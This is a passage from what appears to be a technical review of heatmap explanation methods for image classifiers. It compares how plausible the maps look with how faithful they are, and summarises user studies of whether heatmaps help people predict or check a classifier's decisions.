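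### A worked example

Imagine a classifier that uses the object in 80% of its decisions and the background in the other 20%. Raters approve 90% of the maps that mark the object and 20% of the maps that mark something else. A perfectly faithful method marks the object in 80% of cases, so its approval rate is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

A method that always marks the object, without using any information from the classifier, gets 90% approval. It explains a fifth of the decisions wrongly, yet its approval is 14 percentage points higher than the faithful method's. If the classifier uses the object in only half of its decisions, the faithful method's approval falls to 55%, while the other method's stays at 90%.

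In general, the approval rate in this example is

0.2 + 0.7 × (share of maps that mark the object)

The formula doesn't contain any term for whether the map is correct. The table adds a third method, which marks regions at random and happens to land on the object 30% of the time:

| Decisions that use the object | Faithful method | Always marks the object | Random regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 41% |
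| 80% | 76% | 90% | 41% |
| 50% | 55% | 90% | 41% |
| 20% | 34% | 90% | 41% |

When the classifier always uses the object, the plausible and faithful maps are the same, and voters correctly rate both methods far above the random one. As the classifier uses the object less, the faithful method's maps accurately show this, and voters approve of them less as a result. In the last row, they get less approval than random regions.

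The two leading methods differ only on images where the classifier used the background, and raters prefer the wrong map on those images. Adding more images or raters would therefore increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

The maps that raters reject can be the most useful. In the 80% case, the faithful method produces 20 background maps per 100 decisions, and raters reject 16 of them. A developer who kept only the approved maps would throw away most of the evidence that the classifier has a problem.

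The percentages are invented, and real maps seldom mark only the object or only the background. But the faithful method loses whenever the classifier sometimes uses the background and raters approve object maps more often than background maps. Raters who accepted background evidence more readily would narrow the gap, but the faithful method would win only if they could tell when the classifier had used the background.

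### Maps that show the object whatever the decision

Some real methods behave much like the one that always marks the object. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applied LRP to three standard convolutional networks, using in most layers a rule that passes on only positive contributions. The maps changed with the image but marked the same foreground objects whichever class was being explained. Sixt and colleagues later showed mathematically why such rules lose information about the class.

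Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had already found a similar effect in Guided Backpropagation and its predecessor, DeconvNet, which both produce crisp, detailed maps. They proved that in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image.

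A patch of two pixels with the values (1, 0) shows how this happens. Suppose the network's random filters come in four equally common kinds: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two respond positively to this patch, so the activation function switches the others off. The average of the two active filters is (1, 0), the same as the patch.

The result then depends on how the method treats the weights that connect the filters to the class score. In a random network, about half of these weights are negative. The plain gradient adds up the active filters with both signs, so they largely cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero during the backward pass, so the remaining filters add up in the direction of the patch. Repeating this for every patch reproduces the input image. The choice of class hardly matters, because every class has many positive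 weights.

The small size of convolutional filters is essential. A convolutional network with 64 filters gave a better picture than a network with 70,000 units that were each connected to every pixel.

Trained networks do something similar, but their early filters respond to edges and their later ones to larger patterns, so plain background drops out and a clean drawing of the object remains. Nie and colleagues compared a fully trained VGG-16 with one whose final layers had random weights. Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same maps for both networks, even though the final layers turn the features into class scores.

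They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet barely changed and still showed a panda. Someone who saw such a map next to the label "panda" could not tell that it would look nearly the same for "busby".

Nie and colleagues showed that a map can look meaningful with almost no information about the decision, but they didn't prove that people prefer such maps. They judged by eye that the maps were easier to interpret than noisy gradient maps, and they did not survey anyone. PASTA's rating program even predicted a low plausibility rating for Guided Backpropagation.

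Such a map can also do well on a faithfulness test. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) analyses Guided Backpropagation and positive-only LRP together. It sets out to explain why their maps look interpretable and do well in tests that cover parts of the image, yet barely change when the classifier's weights are randomised. One likely reason for the good test results is that the classifier often uses the most prominent object, so a method that always finds this object will often be right by coincidence.

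### True maps that look wrong

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the opposite case, a faithful map that people would probably reject. The study compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image features. Both recognised horses very accurately.

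The neural network's LRP map marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's marked the lower left corner of the photograph, which contained a line of text naming the source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the PASCAL competition had overlooked these tags for many years.

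Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the maps by editing the images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but had almost no effect on the neural network's. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's output from "car" to "horse". So both maps were right about the tag. Raters asked which map better explains "horse" would almost certainly choose the one that highlights the horse and rider, and their choice would reflect which classifier is more sensible.

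Another example is a neural network trained to play a pinball video game. Its LRP maps did not highlight the flippers, which would look like an obvious mistake to anyone who has played pinball. But the network had learned to score indefinitely by nudging the table, without needing the flippers.

Even an observant person can miss a flaw when looking through heatmaps. The neural network that classified horses properly also had a flaw, which the researchers missed when they looked through its heatmaps for all 20 classes. Their software added padding at the edges of photographs to make them square, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by padding that continued a plain blue sky. The researchers found this only after a program had sorted the heatmaps into groups with similar patterns. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

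### Whether people notice an unexpected cue

In the horse example, someone spotted the tag and thought to test it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when people don't know what to look for. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding an artificial cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every training image of one class. They counted a classifier as flawed if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

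They tested four attribution methods: plain gradients, two methods that average gradients, and Guided Backpropagation. When an image contained the tag, the flawed classifiers' maps generally marked it. Blur was much harder to detect, partly because a heatmap can show that the background mattered but not that its blurriness did.

The maps could also wrongly suggest that a classifier relied on the tag. For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated photographs score close to 0. The flawed classifier's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, but maps for a sound classifier, which did not use the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. An implausible map can therefore also be wrong, and a viewer who trusted it would reject a good classifier.

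In a separate study, 200 participants rated from one to five how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image. Others saw scores for named concepts, the training images that had influenced a prediction most, or only the predictions. One group knew that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant cue and the other did not. The table shows the median ratings:

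| What participants saw | Sound classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Flawed classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led participants without a warning to reject the flawed classifier. With a warning, only those who saw concept scores rejected it. This conclusion slightly understates the effect of the heatmaps, because participants who saw them gave the flawed classifier a median rating one point lower than those who did not. But that median was still 3, the middle of the scale, so the typical participant was unsure about a classifier they should have rejected.

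These participants were judging a classifier, not choosing a favourite heatmap, so the result bears only indirectly on preference. People asked only which map they like have even less reason to treat an odd one as a discovery. The study also didn't test rollout, Grad-CAM or LRP. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the study's pessimism, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. However, it bases this on a new way of scoring explanations, which doesn't measure whether people can read them.

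### Making explanations to please people

The wrong maps described so far were unintended results of how a method works. Researchers can also optimize maps directly for human approval, and several experiments show how this affects faithfulness.

Kazmierczak and colleagues modified RISE, which normally weights each random mask by the class score that the visible parts of the image receive. They replaced this weight with a mixture:

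weight = λ × predicted plausibility rating + (1 − λ) × class score

The predicted rating comes from the PASTA-score, their program for imitating human raters. At λ = 0, the method is ordinary RISE. At λ = 1, the weights depend only on what the program expects people to like. They published results for two images:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home or hotel: predicted rating | 4.13 | 4.19 | 4.32 |
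| Home or hotel: faithfulness | 0.0983 | 0.0874 | 0.0326 |
| Renaissance building: predicted rating | 2.82 | 2.96 | 3.15 |
| Renaissance building: faithfulness | 0.0692 | 0.0731 | 0.0674 |

For the home or hotel, optimising fully for the predicted rating raised it by 0.19 points but cut faithfulness by two thirds. Kazmierczak and colleagues report that at λ = 1 the map began to show false regions of interest and omit others. For the Renaissance building, the predicted rating rose by 0.33 points and faithfulness barely changed.

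Two images can't show which outcome is typical, and both scores are rough. The program's predictions are off by about one point on average, far more than either gain, and no person rated the new maps. The faithfulness score is a type of correlation that hardly distinguished the methods in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues. The second result may reflect the measure more than the map. At λ = 1, the class scores no longer influence the weights, so a nearly unchanged faithfulness score means either that this classifier used what people like to see or that the measure couldn't detect the difference.

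Another of their experiments was more reassuring. For each image, they computed maps for a ResNet50 with 13 existing methods and kept the one with the highest predicted rating, which came from FullGrad nearly half the time. The selected maps had an average faithfulness of 0.0627, compared with 0.0579 across all the methods, so choosing by predicted rating did not reduce faithfulness below the average. Picking the most faithful map for each image might still have scored much higher.

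In one experiment, the rating program could only choose among 13 candidate maps, each calculated from the classifier, but at λ = 1 it could build a new map from whatever regions it rated highly. This probably explains why the results differed. Preference is probably safer for choosing among methods that have already passed a faithfulness test than for designing a new method.

#### Learning from human attention

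Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, trained a method to combine information from inside a network into maps that matched human attention as closely as possible. The maps became more plausible but less faithful for image classifiers, while both qualities improved for object detectors, which locate objects in an image as well as naming them.

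The detectors also produced the best evidence in favour of human judgement. Records of where people looked when doing the same task were generally more faithful to the detectors than existing gradient-based maps, even though the maps are computed from the detector and the records contain no information about it. A detector has to locate objects, so it probably has less opportunity than a classifier to rely on the background. When a model uses evidence this similar to what people use, a map that people find convincing has a good chance of being right.

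#### Training the classifier instead

Researchers can also train the classifier until its maps look right, without changing the attribution method. Dembinsky and colleagues did this with a convolutional network and a vision transformer in their study of clothing pictures with artificial shortcuts. Penalising attribution outside the garment improved the maps much more than it improved the classifiers' behaviour. They also tested whether the new maps were more faithful.

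The study used six attribution methods and a perturbation test that removes pixels starting from either the top or the bottom of the ranking. A heatmap scores well if the classifier changes its prediction soon after the highest-ranked pixels are removed, but keeps it for a long time when the lowest-ranked are removed first. Early removals count the most toward the score.

More plausible maps were not reliably more faithful. The penalties sometimes raised faithfulness for gradient-based maps on the convolutional network, but they raised plausibility much more consistently. Improving the network's behaviour did not guarantee faithful maps either. When the background matched the class in 95% of the training images, training on the garment alone made the network more accurate on new backgrounds and more reliant on the garment, but faithfulness fell for all six attribution methods.

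In one case, the shortcut was a coloured square that matched the class 95% of the time, and the researchers combined all their training techniques. The network relied less on the square, became more accurate without it, and produced maps that concentrated on the garment, but the maps became less faithful. The researchers suggest that training changed the maps more than it changed the network.

Suppose that before training, the network gets 90% of its evidence from the square, and the map correctly gives the square 90% of the attribution. After training, the network gets 60% of its evidence from the square, but the map gives it only 20% of the attribution. Both figures have fallen, as desired, and a rater would see only the improvement, even though the map has gone from accurate to badly misleading.

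Dembinsky and colleagues interpret their results as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a poor guide once people optimise it directly. Agreement with human reasons may be a useful sign of a good classifier until someone trains for it. They acknowledge that their images are synthetic and that perturbation tests may not measure faithfulness properly in classifiers trained this way. They don't rule out such training, which may work well when the target regions reflect real causes.

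Maps can become more plausible even when a network isn't trained to make them so. Nielsen and colleagues studied networks built or trained to withstand noise, which tend to produce cleaner-looking maps. They measured faithfulness by adding a faint copy of each map to the image and recording how far accuracy fell. One type of noise-resistant network scored better on this test when the maps were made with plain gradients, but noise-resistant networks were not more explainable in general, despite their more convincing maps.

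### Whether a convincing map is a proper goal

Jacovi and Goldberg object to pursuing plausibility at all. In their 2021 follow-up paper, they argue that people give explanations for different purposes, such as teaching, assigning blame or persuading, and that the recipient may not share the giver's purpose. Someone who asks why a classifier chose "malignant" wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct. If the classifier is wrong, an accurate explanation reveals an honest mistake, but one designed to persuade is closer to a lie, so they consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. Once users understand what the model did, they can judge for themselves whether it was reasonable.

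Others consider plausibility part of a good explanation. In their review of evaluation methods, Dembinsky and colleagues include agreement with human knowledge and intuition because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) suggests that users may sometimes benefit more from an explanation that makes sense in their situation than from exhaustive detail about the algorithm. Users in that study found technically correct explanations unintelligible and asked for concrete examples linked to the care they provided. But one expert interviewed for the study warned that in critical medical uses a false explanation could be more dangerous.

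Prabhakaran and colleagues also treat human interpretability as something faithfulness tests don't measure. They showed participants only the parts of an image that an explanation had marked and asked them to name the object. Participants were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM. This is a reasonable test of whether people can make sense of the marked regions, but not of the classifier's reasons, because a program that always marked the whole object would do very well.

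The two sides are partly talking about different properties, readability and plausibility. A map is readable if people can tell which regions it marks and how strongly, and plausible if they agree that those regions should matter. The map that marked the corner with the source tag was easy to read, but hardly anyone would have called the tag a good reason for "horse". Designers can make a map more readable without hiding such evidence, for example by choosing a colour scale that users find clear. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies when designers let users' opinions decide which regions the map marks.

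Blurring an LRP map makes it easier to read, but it also gives relevance to pixels that had none and can merge two separate pieces of evidence into one. A designer who smooths the maps because users prefer them that way should run the faithfulness tests on the smoothed version as well.

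## Whether heatmaps help people predict or check a classifier

People can't be mistaken about which heatmap they like, but they can be mistaken about what a classifier will do. Studies of utility therefore give participants a task with right and wrong answers and measure whether heatmaps improve their scores. Four tasks are common, and people can do well at each without understanding the classifier:

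| Task | What participants do | How they could do well anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Say what the classifier will answer for an image | Give the true class, if the classifier is usually right |
| Estimate accuracy | Say what percentage of a class it gets right | Guess a typical percentage every time |
| Spot errors | Say whether a prediction is correct | Recognise the object themselves |
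| Recognise the class | Name the object from the highlighted parts alone | Look for any telling part of the object |

These shortcuts make a raw score hard to interpret. If a classifier is right about 90% of images, someone who always guesses that it will choose the true class will be right 90% of the time, with or without a map. Careful studies include many of the classifier's mistakes and compare participants who see maps with others who don't. Some add a group that sees maps containing no information about the classifier, since people may try harder when they see an explanation.

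### Three evaluations of the same maps

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation using participants' opinions and performance, as well as mathematical metrics. The 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, each saw maps from only one method. In each of 12 rounds, they studied three photographs of one class with their heatmaps, estimated how often a ResNet50 classified that class correctly, and predicted which of six further photographs it would get right. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and trust from one to five.

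| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in accuracy estimates, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics on which the method was best, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Participants' opinions of the three methods did not clearly differ, but those who used Grad-CAM performed best, while Guided Backpropagation scored best on the metrics. Grad-CAM users estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than both other groups, but they were significantly better at predicting its output on single photographs only when compared with LIME users. The result surprised Kares and colleagues, who had predicted before the study that Guided Backpropagation would do best on both opinions and performance.

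Grad-CAM's lead is small, and the display may explain part of it. Its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's lay over a faint one and Guided Backpropagation's had no photograph behind them. The original photograph appeared just above every map, but participants using LIME or Guided Backpropagation had to match the two by eye. The study had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the three methods helped. Participants got 37% to 40% of their predictions wrong, which is only somewhat better than guessing.

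### LRP: predicting and recognising

The study by Alqaraawi and colleagues did include a group without maps. That group predicted the network's answers slightly less well than the group with LRP maps, which got 60.7% right. The network, a VGG16, could detect 20 kinds of object, and participants had to predict its detection of cats and horses in 14 new images. For each new image, they could study 12 similar ones with the network's answers. Half the participants also saw LRP maps of these examples, but nobody saw a map of the new image. Participants therefore had to learn something general about the network and apply it, which is harder than reading the answer off a map.

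The improvement was barely significant (p = 0.045), and the overall scores were poor. The network detected an animal in 10 of the 14 images, sometimes wrongly, so a participant who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. The participants didn't know this proportion, but the comparison shows how little they had learned about the network.

Across both groups, participants correctly predicted the network's output for 79.4% of the images it got right, but only 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of the animals it missed. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for these mistakes, 49.2% and 43.8%, which may be for the participants with maps. If so, those without maps would have scored about 45% and 30%, the two groups would have done equally well on images the network got right, and the maps would have helped mainly with its mistakes. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design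 does not support firm conclusions about each type of outcome.

The maps also changed which features participants thought the network responds to. Parts of the animal or things close to it, such as legs, outline or a saddle, made up 83.9% of the features named by people with maps, compared with 54.6% for people without maps. People without maps mentioned background and colour more often. If the network depended on lighting or contrast, the maps may have drawn attention away from the real cause.

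LRP did well on an easier task. Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, showed people an almost black image and uncovered it in 15 steps over a minute, starting with the pixels a heatmap ranked highest. Participants typed the object's name as soon as they recognised it, and could try again after a wrong answer. The 102 images came from 17 classes, and the 76 people who registered completed 3,836 rounds.

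Two of the four maps, LRP and occlusion, explained a ResNet-50. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records the drop in the classifier's confidence. The third map came from ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of an image with examples it has learned. The fourth came from a game in which human players marked the parts that identify an object.

| Map | Rounds in which people recognised the object | Average pixels uncovered |
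|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 |
| LRP | 84% | 3,332 |
| Human-made | 81% | 3,007 |
| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 |

ProtoPNet's lead is hard to interpret because its maps could uncover more of the image. LRP did about as well as the human-made maps, although it often selected different pixels and its pixel ranking correlated only weakly with theirs. Different sets of pixels can evidently be enough to recognise an object.

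Like Prabhakaran and colleagues' naming test, this task measures how well people can recognise the object from the uncovered pixels, regardless of which pixels the classifier relied on. If the test used the classifier that recognised horses by a source tag, a faithful map would uncover a line of text, and hardly anyone would type "horse". Dawoud and colleagues acknowledge that showing only the top 10% to 15% of features may hide such flaws. They also left out negative relevance, so the test covers only part of what an LRP map can show.

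### Grad-CAM: useful for some questions

Grad-CAM's usefulness depends heavily on what people need to find out. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested six attribution methods on three classifiers with 1,150 online participants. Participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated the procedure twice. A method's utility score is its group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who never saw heatmaps, so a score above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

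| What the classifier distinguished | Accuracy without maps | Accuracy after Grad-CAM | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves and huskies, mainly by the background | 62% | 82% | 1.34 |
| Leaves from two plant families | 75% | 83% | 1.10 |
| Two species of fox, often confused | 60% | 54% | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for the biased wolf classifier, where participants only had to notice that the classifier relied on the background. Three other methods helped with the leaves, but Grad-CAM's gain there was not statistically significant. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image the classifier used, but not what about that part mattered. If the heatmaps for both fox species mark the ears, a person still doesn't know which ear shape makes the classifier choose one species over the other.

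The study didn't test LRP itself, but it tested a closely related method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient. This method scored 1.06 on the wolves, 1.05 on the leaves and 0.95 on the foxes, with no significant benefit on any of them. Its noisy maps are not representative of those from better LRP rules, so this is weak evidence that Grad-CAM is more useful than LRP for finding a bias.

#### Checking individual predictions

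People who use a classifier often need to decide whether to accept a particular answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) studied this task in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They gave 320 lay people an image, a ResNet-34's answer and its confidence score. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One type of heatmap was a control, made by a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier.

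The test images were a mixture of correct answers, ordinary mistakes and mistakes caused by deliberate tiny changes to the image. The table shows how often participants judged the answers correctly:

| Shown with the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Prominent object (control) | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

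Grad-CAM made almost no difference on either set. Its results look better when Nguyen and colleagues leave out the deliberately altered images and weight the rest to match how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. A simple program that accepted every answer above a set confidence was then right 80.8% of the time. People shown only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and those shown heatmaps did two to four points better. The control map helped by a similar amount, so the gain may not have come from anything the heatmaps revealed about the classifier. People shown the control map also rejected more answers than others did, which helps whenever the classifier is wrong.

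For dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the simple program alone. Most participants couldn't tell the breeds apart themselves, so a heatmap highlighting the right part of a dog gave them little basis for rejecting the label. Machine learning experts didn't do better with Grad-CAM either. Five of them averaged 68.0% on ImageNet images, compared with 76.7% for six experts who saw similar training images, though these groups are too small for a firm comparison.

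Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022), in *HIVE*, found that people tend to accept whatever a map accompanies. In 19 studies with 50 participants each, they tested Grad-CAM and three other ways of explaining a classifier. They hid the names of the classes so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw one prediction with its map and judged whether it was correct. In another, they saw maps for four classes and chose the correct class, with a 25% chance of guessing it. The results for Grad-CAM were:

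| | Birds, classifier right | Birds, classifier wrong | ImageNet, classifier right | ImageNet, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Chose the correct class from four | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |

Participants believed two thirds of the classifier's wrong predictions about birds, almost the same proportion as for its correct ones. When asked to identify the correct class themselves, they did well only if the classifier had been right. The maps still contained some information about what the classifier had predicted, because participants asked to pick the class it had chosen were right for 53.6% of its mistakes on birds.

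Even so, people valued having explanations. On average across the studies, they said they would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. In high-risk uses, this could mean giving up a lot of accuracy for explanations that rarely helped them find mistakes.

### Expecting the classifier to see what people see

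Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, suggest that people struggle to predict a classifier's mistakes because they assume it will give the answer they would give themselves. The researchers call this belief projection, and it works well when the classifier is right.

In the study, 631 participants predicted which of two labels, such as "barn" or "flagpole", a ResNet-50 would give a picture. The ResNet-50 had misclassified two thirds of the pictures. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw example images selected to be helpful, along with heatmaps of the kind RISE produces.

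| Participants correctly predicted | No explanation | Examples and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's right answers | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| The classifier's wrong answers | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All its answers in the study | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The explanations made participants better at predicting mistakes and worse at predicting correct answers. These participants saw examples as well as heatmaps, so the results don't isolate the effect of the heatmaps. According to Yang and colleagues, the heatmaps mainly helped people detect mistakes in familiar categories, while the examples helped them predict correct answers in unfamiliar ones. People need to know what barns look like to see that a heatmap of a barn marks the wrong thing.

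Whether explanations help overall depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If the rates in the table also held for a classifier that is right 90% of the time, participants would correctly predict 80.0% of its answers without explanations (0.9 × 85.3 + 0.1 × 32.5) and 75.4% with them (0.9 × 78.9 + 0.1 × 44.0). At these rates, explanations would raise participants' overall accuracy only if the classifier was wrong on more than about 36% of images. They could still be worth having if missing a mistake does much more harm than doubting a correct answer.

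### The wider record

The most comprehensive overview is Müller's review, *How explainable AI affects human performance*, based on a literature search in February 2024. Of its 68 studies, 47 compared people who had heatmaps with people who had none. Of those 47, 55% found some benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found some harm. The percentages overlap because one study can find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. They also count studies regardless of effect size, so the 55% doesn't mean that heatmaps help about half the time.

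The task explains much of the variation. Heatmaps were most consistently useful for finding biases in a classifier, as with the wolves and huskies. They seldom helped people classify images themselves, except as feedback when people were learning to tell similar categories apart. In one medical study, heatmaps improved doctors' diagnoses when the disease was present but led them to see disease in healthy patients.

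Müller also found that heatmaps usually helped people judge the classifier when its answer was wrong, and had no effect or did harm when its answer was right. They helped people judge the image only when the classifier was right, because a heatmap of a wrong answer directs attention to the wrong place.

The choice of attribution method mattered less consistently. Of the 38 studies that used more than one version of heatmap, 47% reported differences in performance, 24% found none, and the rest did not compare them. Even deliberately distorting the maps often had little effect. For instance, people estimated the ages of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. Explanations that add more information usually did better. Plain heatmaps did worse in 76% of the 25 studies that compared them with extended versions or other kinds of explanation.

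Where methods did differ, the better one could depend on the image. The review describes an experiment by Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2024) in which people classified scenes from the parts that a method had selected. They did better with XRAI than with Grad-CAM when one object defined the class, but better with Grad-CAM when the scene was complex.

Participants did only somewhat better than guessing in a 2025 study by Kares and colleagues, and hardly better than guessing in a study of colour scales by Labarta and colleagues the same year.

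#### What to expect from rollout

None of the user studies described here measured how well people perform with attention rollout. Most studies in Müller's review used convolutional networks, which rollout can't run on. We can't infer people's performance with rollout from the Grad-CAM results, but we can make some predictions from rollout's formula.

In Kim and colleagues' four-way choice, rollout would produce four identical maps, so participants could only guess. Rollout could do better at revealing a bias like the one in the wolf classifier, because a map doesn't have to be class-specific to show that the network takes its information from the background. A study of rollout should therefore include both kinds of task, since the first alone could make it look useless and the second alone could make it look as good as any other method.

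### Whether other scores predict usefulness

Testing how well people perform with heatmaps is slow and expensive. Preference could be a cheaper way to predict utility, but the evidence for this is weak. In the study by Kares and colleagues, satisfaction was nearly the same for all three methods, although performance differed. They also describe an earlier study in which 20 participants preferred Grad-CAM to LIME and found it easier to understand, but predicted the classifier's output about equally well with both. That study had only five predictions per condition, so it could have detected only a large difference.

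Localisation scores are also poor predictors of how much a heatmap helps people. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of only 0.15 to 0.22 between how well Grad-CAM maps located the object in ImageNet pictures and how well people judged the classifier's answers. The correlations were close to zero for dog breeds and for the other attribution method they tested. Kim and colleagues also found almost no relationship between the two.

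Perturbation tests (explained in the section on faithfulness) have a mixed record of identifying which heatmaps help people. In the tasks where heatmaps helped, Colin and colleagues found that some of the least useful methods had the best scores on deletion, one of these tests. Choosing a method by its deletion score may therefore not give users the most helpful maps. The result doesn't prove that more faithful maps are less useful, because there were only six methods and deletion is an uncertain measure of faithfulness.

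Kares and colleagues compared classes instead of methods, checking whether people estimated the classifier's accuracy better for classes whose maps had better metric scores. Estimates were better for classes with better deletion scores when the maps came from LIME or Guided Backpropagation, and for classes whose maps overlapped more with the object when they came from Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation. Other results were the opposite. For example, estimates were worse for classes whose LIME maps had better insertion scores.

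These associations are less certain than their p-values suggest, because they depend on only 12 classes. The analysis allowed for some participants being better than others, but not for some classes being harder. A few difficult classes that happened to have unusual maps could have produced an apparent association.

Kares and colleagues may have read the sparseness scale backwards, which would explain one of their stranger results. They treat a low sparseness score as the sign of a concise map, which makes Guided Backpropagation the least concise method, although their other measure of complexity ranks it as the most concise. In Quantus, the software they used, a higher sparseness score normally means a more concentrated map. If that applies here, Guided Backpropagation was best on five metrics instead of four, and more concise maps went with better estimates in two of the groups, as the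 researchers had expected.

### What usefulness says about faithfulness

If people predict a classifier's output better after seeing its heatmaps than after seeing control maps, the heatmaps probably contain information about the classifier. On the wolves and huskies, people predicted better with Grad-CAM heatmaps than with control maps. Colin and colleagues computed the control maps without the classifier, highlighting whatever stood out in each picture, and participants who saw them did slightly worse than those who saw no maps. Preference studies rarely provide such evidence, because their participants don't have to make predictions that can be checked against the classifier's output.

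But to predict the wolf classifier, people only had to learn that it used the background rather than the animal. They could have learned this from a map that marked the trees when the classifier used the snow, so their success doesn't show that each map marked the right part of the background.

A map can also help for reasons unrelated to the classifier's evidence. The prominent-object map in Nguyen and colleagues' study may have helped by drawing attention to the object the label was supposed to name. The random but sensible-looking highlights of Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary text classifier would instead help users tell when an answer was likely to be right.

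Another problem is that a map shown during the test can reveal the classifier's answer. Suppose a method put a red dot on the left whenever the classifier answered "wolf" and on the right for "husky". People would soon predict every answer correctly without learning how the classifier reached it. Colin and colleagues prevented this by removing the maps before each test, and Alqaraawi and colleagues did so by showing maps only for the examples.

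Poor performance doesn't show that a map is unfaithful either. A complete list of a network's weights would describe its calculations perfectly, but nobody could use it to predict an answer. Fine-grained LRP maps may have a milder version of this problem if people can't tell which of the many marked edges matter. The fox maps scored about as well for faithfulness as those for the other two classifiers and were no more complex, yet people learned nothing useful from them. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap might not have helped, because participants needed to know what the classifier had recognised in the marked region.
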